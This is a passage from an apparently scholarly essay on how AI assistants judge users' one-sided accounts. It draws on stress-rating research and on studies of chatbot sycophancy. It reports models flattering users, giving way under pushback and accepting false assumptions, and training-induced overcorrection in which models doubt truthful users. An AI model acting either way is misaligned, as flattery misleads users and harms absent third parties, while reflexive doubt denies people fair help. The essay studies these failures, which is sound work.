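Raters who never meet the person also depend on the interviewer. In Nicholson and colleagues' study, the panel that scored the events did not know which participants were patients, but the interviewers did, and they may have questioned the patients harder.

Deciding what counts as a reaction is also difficult. If the employee says that her manager was "cold" to her on Tuesday, an assistant could delete this as her impression or keep it as something that happened. Deleting it might remove the best evidence that she is in trouble, but keeping it might let her anxiety influence the account again. Her fear is also some evidence of danger. Contextual threat is therefore better used alongside her own judgment than in place of it.

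If fit depends on what the particular person cares about, how most people would feel may be the wrong standard for someone with unusual concerns. Raters know the person's history, so they can allow for some of this. If a man has bred racing pigeons for thirty years, they can treat a fire in the loft as more than the loss of some birds. But if a concern shows up only in how someone feels, leaving those feelings out of the write-up removes the evidence for it.

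Some of the scoring rules make this worse. *Web-Based Measure of Life Events Using Computerized Life Events and Assessment Record* (Bifulco, Spence and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which an event counts as severe only if it centres on the person, alone or jointly with someone close. Events centred on a possession have a separate category. If raters put the sale of the ring in that category, it could not count as severe, however much the ring meant to the woman. This makes the rule a poor way to judge her grief, though it may be reasonable for studying the causes of depression in hundreds of people.

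Most people's reactions may not fit the facts either, as with the audience that believes a false rumour of a fire.

The two to four hours cover a year or more of someone's life, and a handful of questions might be enough for one missing name. The bigger obstacle is that people often write to an AI on the day something happens, when nobody can yet say how much threat will remain a week later.

### Shorter and automated versions

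Bifulco and colleagues replaced the interviewer with a website called CLEAR. People chose events from lists, added details from menus and rated the severity themselves, with examples to guide them. Thirty people completed both CLEAR and the interview. The two methods recorded 184 events in total, but only 48 appeared in both. For those 48, the CLEAR ratings matched the interview ratings on 59% of the events rated severe in the interview and 65% of the rest, where random guessing would be expected to match half of each.

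Among the 328 people who used CLEAR, 41.4% of those who reported a severe event were depressed, compared with 16.8% of those who did not report one. But people rated their own events, so this result has the weakness that Brown and Harris designed the LEDS to avoid.

Cole, Corneau and colleagues (2025) used independent raters but no interview, which is closer to what an AI could do with a chat. In *Researcher-Rated “Snapshots” of Stress*, they asked 378 adults to describe how the pandemic had changed each of eleven areas of their lives, using roughly three factual sentences per area and leaving out how they felt. Two raters who had not seen the participants' own ratings scored each answer, and their scores agreed closely (0.91 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement).

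People were good at leaving out their feelings when asked. Raters flagged only 1.3% of answers as too emotional, but about 20% as having too little detail to score. A chatbot could ask follow-up questions, which the raters couldn't do.

The raters' scores were also less tied to personality. Scores on a standard stress questionnaire correlated at 0.62 with neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, while the raters' scores correlated with it at only 0.17 for relationships and 0.30 for other areas. When participants rated the same eleven areas themselves, they were explicitly asked how they felt the pandemic had affected them, yet their ratings correlated with neuroticism at only 0.19 and 0.20. Most of the difference from the questionnaire may therefore come from asking about one area of life at a time, rather than from removing feelings. Cole and colleagues had no interviews to compare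 the scores with, so they don't claim to have measured what actually happened to people.

Language models can apply a written rating scale much as experts do. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures*, Galatzer-Levy, Pan and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read veterans' accounts of leaving the military and rate their stress from 1 to 5. On the 20 accounts that ten experts also rated, the model's scores agreed with the experts' average at 0.95. The model rated all 106 accounts in under half an hour, and the researchers estimate that the experts would have needed at least 175 hours.

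However, the model was rating strain rather than contextual threat. Its instructions defined stress as the "psychological and emotional strain" that veterans experienced, and the accounts still included their feelings. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with the veterans' own ratings of how difficult the change had been. That is a good result for a measure of strain, but a measure of circumstances should be able to give a low score to an easy change that someone found very hard.

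A model could learn a lot about a user from the way an account is written, even if the account states no feelings. *Natural language processing of youth speech predicts psychopathology across adolescence* (2026), as described by Neuroscience News, analyzed interviews in which more than 200 children talked about stressful events. Language software predicted the children's psychiatric diagnoses six years later better than expert panels' ratings of the events' severity did. The children's use of small words such as pronouns and conjunctions was more informative than their descriptions of what had happened. A model asked to rate a situation from the user's own words might therefore be influenced by signs of depression in the writing style. Rewriting the whole account in neutral language would be safer than deleting only the sentences that state feelings.

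An AI can be told to ignore the words "I'm terrified", but it has still read them. To follow the LEDS more closely, one model could ask the questions and write a neutral account, and a second model could score that account without ever seeing the conversation. The first model would still decide what to leave out, and its account could reflect the user's slant.

Human raters still usually do this kind of work. *Monitoring Within-Person Dynamics in Adolescents Hospitalized for Acute Suicidal Distress*, a study plan from September 2026, has two people independently score each account of a stressful event. Researchers could test a model by giving it vignettes that LEDS panels have already scored, then the same vignettes with the person's reactions put back. If the model's scores rose when the only addition was "I'm terrified", it would not be measuring contextual threat.

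## How AI systems treat users' accounts, and how far they should defer

Raters who judge contextual threat score the employee's situation after a long interview and aren't told that she is terrified. A chatbot reads about her terror along with the rest of her message, and usually answers within seconds. Much of the research on how chatbots treat such messages is about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or affirm a user more than the evidence warrants.

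### Both sides of the same quarrel

A chatbot may take a user's side because the user is right. To tell sycophancy from good judgment, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 language models two versions of the same conflicts. The first version came from 1,591 posts on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had cleared the writer in every post. The researchers then had GPT-4o retell each dispute from the side of the person who had behaved badly. Each model read the two versions separately and answered only whether the writer was at fault.

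On average, the models cleared both writers in 48% of the pairs. A model like that could easily tell the woman with the ring that she had done nothing wrong, and then tell her sister the same.

Clearing both writers isn't always flattery, though, because two accounts of a quarrel can differ in their facts as well as their viewpoint. If the sister mentions an agreement to sell the jewellery and the woman leaves it out, a reader who believed each account in turn could reasonably clear both. Some of the 48% may therefore come from models taking each account as true rather than favouring its writer. The Reddit voters saw only the original posts, so there is no human figure to compare with the 48%.

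The automatic rewriting made this problem worse. Wang audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful ones, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also varied the prompts and concluded that some of the sycophancy was genuine, particularly when a model was already uncertain.

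Models differ widely on this test. The table includes one newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested on the same 1,591 pairs.

| Model | Cleared both writers | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | Cheng, Yu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | Cheng, Yu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | Wang |
| GPT-4o | 40% | Cheng, Yu and colleagues |
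| GPT-5.4-mini | 25% | Naveed and Fain |
| GPT-5 | 22% | Cheng, Yu and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | Cheng, Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | Cheng, Yu and colleagues |

Two of the older models have the best two scores, so this kind of sycophancy doesn't automatically decrease as models improve. When Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, its sycophancy rate fell only from 25% to 19%.

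A model can also do well on these pairs without challenging users' assumptions. Cheng, Yu and colleagues collected 3,777 statements that take something for granted, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", which is close to what the depressed man wrote. The models did not challenge the assumption in 86% of cases, and GPT-5 did not in about 95%. On ordinary requests for advice, the models accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60% for human advisers. Most people asking for advice presumably describe their problem fairly well, so even an ideal adviser would accept some users' framing.

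### Real conversations

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, draws on a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

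The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships still accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. Sometimes it read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user had asked it to.

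Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and hears only one side. The comparison can't establish this, because giving in to pushback counts as sycophancy and can happen only in conversations with pushback.

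To retrain the model, Anthropic first identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It then wrote artificial conversations about relationships with the same patterns. The model in training produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

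Anthropic tested the new model on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The model received the start of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own. This makes the test hard, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and sycophancy fell in other areas too.

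Anthropic points out that many things change between one model and the next, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. Claude models also did the grading, and staff checked only a small part of it by hand. The transcripts can't show what users did afterwards or whether their accounts were true.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 gave a better reply, saying that the texts themselves weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It judged the texts by reading them and relied on the user's word for the anxiety, which is roughly the approach that the evidence in the earlier sections suggests.

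### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how sycophancy affects users in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute posted on Reddit, where voters had blamed the writer. They then read an AI reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the voters. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

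Both experiments used a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference that the sycophantic AI made, compared with the other one.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Repairing the conflict could mean apologising, putting something right or changing their own behaviour. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the explanation. The woman with the ring is already thinking about her sister's conduct, and an AI that never raises her sister's reasons doesn't help her see more of the situation.

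Participants reported only what they were willing to do, and in the live chats the researchers had no independent record of who was in the right. If the sister did steal the ring, the woman isn't wrong to be less willing to apologise. The first experiment also compared the agreeing AI with one that took the other side, so criticism may have made people more willing to apologise, rather than agreement making them less willing.

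Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They compared sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less. The two sets of results are compatible if much of the effect depends on what the sycophantic AI is compared with.

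Repeated use may have different drawbacks. In a three-week study by the same group, participants who talked to sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the difference to these participants comparing the people they knew with an AI that made them feel almost as well understood.

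### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the rules most relevant to one-sided accounts. A model should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

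By this rule, the woman's fury isn't a request to take her side. She would be making that request if she wrote "just be on my side tonight, I can't face being fair to her". An AI could then sympathize with her anger without making up a judgment about her sister.

The Spec also has new guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user intends and prefers. This could help an AI recognise concerns such as the visa the employee mentioned last month.

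Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email and help them think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. So if the woman asks for help with a furious text to her sister, the AI can suggest waiting until the morning, and should then help her write it if she still wants to.

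Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in hard cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Anthropic writes that good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy, and that its constitution emphasises both. The constitution, published in January 2026, describes flattery as corrosive and paternalism as disrespectful. Anthropic also accepts in it that Claude usually can't check what people tell it. If Claude acts on a sensible reading of the information it has, Anthropic considers that reasonable even if the information turns out to be false, and places part of the responsibility on whoever supplied it. This rule assigns blame fairly, but it doesn't help the sister, who may lose a relationship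 because Claude reasonably believed something untrue.

Both companies' rules on autonomy protect the user's right to decide what to do. The woman can cut off contact with her sister for any reason or none. But that right gives her no special authority on whether the two of them had agreed to sell the ring, so an AI can fully respect her decision and still doubt her account.

### Five policies, tested on the same messages

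Each of the three users could have written exactly the same message in two very different situations.

| User | If the account is true | If the account is distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious employee | The rest of her team is on the invitation, and her manager is drafting a dismissal letter | The organiser used an old list, and she has left out the praise she got on Monday |
| Depressed man | His friend usually answers within an hour and is avoiding him, and he has hardly heard from anyone else for months | His friend often takes a week to answer, and rang him shortly before the silence began |
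| Woman with the ring | Their mother left the ring to both daughters, and her sister sold it secretly and kept the money | The sisters had agreed to sell the jewellery, and the money paid for the funeral |

An AI sees the same words whether a user's account is true or distorted, so its first reply has to work in both cases. It is easy to find a policy that works in only one of them.

**Accepting everything** serves two of the users well if their accounts are true. The employee starts looking for another job early, and the woman hears, correctly, that her sister wronged her. If the accounts are distorted, the employee may, because of an old mailing list, accuse her manager of plotting against her, and the woman may fall out with a sister who did what they had agreed. The man gets a bad reply either way. Even if his friend is avoiding him and he is badly isolated, an AI can't know that nobody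 cares about him, and telling a depressed man so could be dangerous. If the sister also wrote in with her own version, the AI would have to accept two conflicting accounts.

An AI that **discounts users' accounts in proportion to their apparent distress** will discount an employee's account most when she most needs someone to listen, because an employee who really is about to lose her job has every reason to sound terrified. If her account is distorted, the AI will be correct to reassure her, but only by luck. Anxiety and anger can distort what people say, but even someone who raises many false alarms gives some evidence of danger when she raises one, as the calculation with invented numbers showed.

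An AI that discounted accounts by how distressed they sounded would also trust the man too much. He names no feeling and writes flatly, but his conclusion about everybody he knows goes furthest beyond the evidence. The same policy would favour anyone who can lie calmly. It would heavily discount the furious woman's account, although her anger has no bearing on who owned the ring. If her account is true, treating her as unreliable because she is an angry person comes close to testimonial injustice.

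**The AI could defer on feelings and concerns, but not on events or interpretations.** It would then accept that the employee is terrified, that the man feels uncared for if he says so, and that the ring mattered to the woman. It wouldn't accept that the employee will be dismissed, that nobody cares about the man, or that the sister meant to hide the sale. These replies would contain few mistakes, whatever the users' actual situations are.

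They also offer little help. The woman wants to know if she is right to be furious, and an AI that only acknowledges her fury hasn't answered her. The policy needs adjusting for events too. Asking her for proof that her sister sold the ring would be absurd, since people are seldom wrong about such things. An AI can trust a plain report like that unless something contradicts it, while treating her view of her sister's motives as one possibility among several.

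**An AI can give a conditional verdict.** It can tell the woman, "If it happened as you say, anger fits." Unlike the endorsements and dismissals above, this is true whether or not her account is distorted. It also answers her question, because she learns that her anger has good grounds if her account is true. If the account is false, the AI at least hasn't told her that her sister did wrong.

How useful the verdict is depends on its condition. "If your employer is about to fire you, fear fits" doesn't help the employee, because it assumes what she needs to find out. "If it happened as you say" is also weak, because the woman's account could be true and still leave out an agreement to sell. A better condition states the missing fact: "If part of the ring was yours and you hadn't agreed to sell it, your sister wronged you, and anger fits."

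For the employee, a good condition is one that would make the risk of dismissal serious, such as "If everyone else on your team is on that list and your firm is cutting jobs, you have good reason to be worried." For the man, it should be about his friend, such as "If he's avoiding you, it makes sense to be hurt." The AI should also tell the man that one friend's behavior can't show that nobody cares about him.

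**The AI could ask for a fact that would separate the possibilities.** Under all the other policies, the AI gives the same reply in two different situations, but a question can tell them apart. It could ask the employee who else is on the invitation, the man how long his friend usually takes to answer, and the woman whether the sisters had ever discussed selling the jewellery. Truthful answers to all three questions would differ between the two columns of the table above.

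A question is useful only if people in the two situations would tend to answer it differently. "How frightened are you?" is not useful, because the employee would give much the same answer in both. "Why do you think they want to get rid of you?" is worse, because it encourages her to argue that they do. Good questions ask about something the user has seen, can easily remember and has no strong reason to slant. The woman does have a reason to slant her answer about the jewellery, but she would find it harder to deny an agreement when asked than to leave it out of her account.

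But an AI that answers distress with nothing but a question leaves the user waiting for a reply.

The last three policies work best together, because each does something the others don't. An AI might write to the woman: "I can see how much this has hurt you. If the ring was partly yours and you never agreed to sell it, your sister wronged you and you have good reason to be angry. Had the two of you talked about what to do with your mother's jewellery?" The AI defers to her about her feelings in the first sentence, gives a verdict she can check in the second, and asks for the information it most needs in the third.

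The AI might write to the employee: "That sounds frightening, especially with your visa depending on this job. One missing name isn't much to go on, but it would mean more if you normally go to this meeting. Do you?" If she says that she always goes and that the firm announced cuts on Friday, the AI should become more worried along with her and help her prepare.

After the man's reply, the AI should also ask whether he is thinking of suicide, without waiting to work out what his friend is doing.

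An AI often doesn't need to question a user's account. If someone complains that a stranger pushed in front of him at a bus stop, the AI can just sympathise, because nothing important depends on the stranger's side of the story. Cheng, Yu and colleagues warn that asking for clarification or evidence every time would make conversations worse. It makes sense to ask when a different answer would change the advice, unless the user is in urgent danger. If a user writes that her partner is outside and has threatened to kill her, the AI should help her get to safety without first checking whether she has read him correctly.

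### Objections to conditional verdicts and questions

The woman is certain that everything happened as she says. When an AI tells her that her anger fits if her account is accurate, she will conclude that it fits, which follows logically from what she believes. So users who take a conditional verdict as an unconditional one aren't necessarily reading carelessly, because they may have no doubt that the condition is met.

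This is another reason to name a specific fact. She may be sure of her story and still pause at "if you never agreed to sell it", because she has to think about whether they did. It also helps to cover both possibilities: "If you had agreed to sell it, she may still have owed you a phone call, but that's a much smaller thing." Some users will still overlook the condition, particularly when they are furious. Researchers could find out how many by asking users after the chat what the AI had concluded about the other person.

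Questions carry a different risk, which is that users may take them for disbelief. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though it had been instructed to stay respectful. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5), although it did much better on a separate test of truthfulness under pressure.

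Those participants were arguing about plastic bags and working hours, and someone describing a quarrel with her sister would probably mind disagreement more. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it. If it was the expression, an AI can do a good deal about it by acknowledging the feeling first, saying why it is asking, and choosing questions that a supporter would ask. A friend who wanted the woman to get her money back would ask, "Did your mother leave a will?"

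An AI that asks good questions may still lose some users to one that doesn't. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, and those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best. But people in the three-week study also felt increasingly understood by the neutral AI, though more slowly, so agreement isn't the only way to make someone feel understood.

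For anxious users, checking can add to the anxiety. Clinicians who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety find that reassurance often relieves patients for an hour, and then they need more. An employee who has learned to look for facts that would tell one explanation from another might start asking the AI every evening to interpret her manager's tone of voice.

An AI can avoid encouraging this. If she has already asked her manager about Thursday's meeting, the AI can tell her that nothing has changed since yesterday and that no email will make her certain, then turn to what would help her live with the doubt. An AI with a record of earlier chats could notice that this is the fifth evening. Consistency also matters, because a user who has seen an answer change once has a reason to ask again. Sonnet 4.6 gave the user who asked about clingy texts one answer, then a different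 one after the user pushed back.

### Overcorrection

Training against sycophancy could make a model doubt people who are telling the truth. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found a similar problem when they used instructions to reduce sycophancy. Telling models to be less validating or less indirect removed validation and indirectness even where they were appropriate. When the researchers added "when it is appropriate to do so", the models tended to apply the instruction to every message or to none.

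GPT-4o did both. Without the instruction, it accepted the user's framing in about 94% of ordinary requests for advice. With it, GPT-4o accepted the framing in about 2%, compared with 60% for human advisers. But on statements with a doubtful assumption built in, which it was supposed to question, its acceptance rate rose from about 84% to about 98%.

Training produced a milder version of the same result. The researchers trained a small Llama model to validate users where human advisers had, and not where they hadn't. On new advice questions, it validated people 12 percentage points less often than the advisers did. A model can withhold sympathy from someone it believes, so this is only indirect evidence about how such a model would treat a true account.

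Putting accuracy first need not make a model contrary. In one test of whether models echo users' stated opinions, the accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary version. A model completely indifferent to users' views would agree 50% of the time. Even with an average close to 50%, the accuracy-first version could still have doubted many users who were right.

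The usual measures wouldn't reveal the problem. In the ELEPHANT pairs, a model counts as sycophantic if it tells both writers they weren't at fault, so a model that blamed every writer would get a perfect score of zero. Anthropic's test used only conversations in which earlier models had been too agreeable, so a model that disagreed with everyone could also do well.

Suppose that 80 out of every 100 people who complain to an AI about a relative are largely right. An AI that endorses every complaint would misjudge 20 of these people. An AI that doubts every complaint would misjudge 80, yet it would score far better on a test of sycophancy.

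This matters most when users push back. Anthropic counts keeping to a position under challenge as a good sign, and lists a flood of one-sided detail among the things that make Claude give way. But an AI also needs detail. It might suggest that the sisters may have agreed to sell the ring. If the woman answers that they never discussed it and that she has her sister's text saying "I knew you'd say no", the AI should change its mind. If she answers only that it is taking her sister's side, she has given it no reason to. Training that treated both replies simply as pushback from a user with one side of the story would teach the model to ignore the first as well as the second.

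A better test would begin with all the facts of an invented dispute. People would use them to write several messages, some honest and complete, some slanted, and some in which the user pushes back with a relevant fact or with mere annoyance. Testers would then count how often a model endorsed an accusation that the facts didn't support and how often it doubted one that they did. A developer who reported only the first number could halve it by making the model harder to convince, without revealing how many more truthful users the model doubted as a result.
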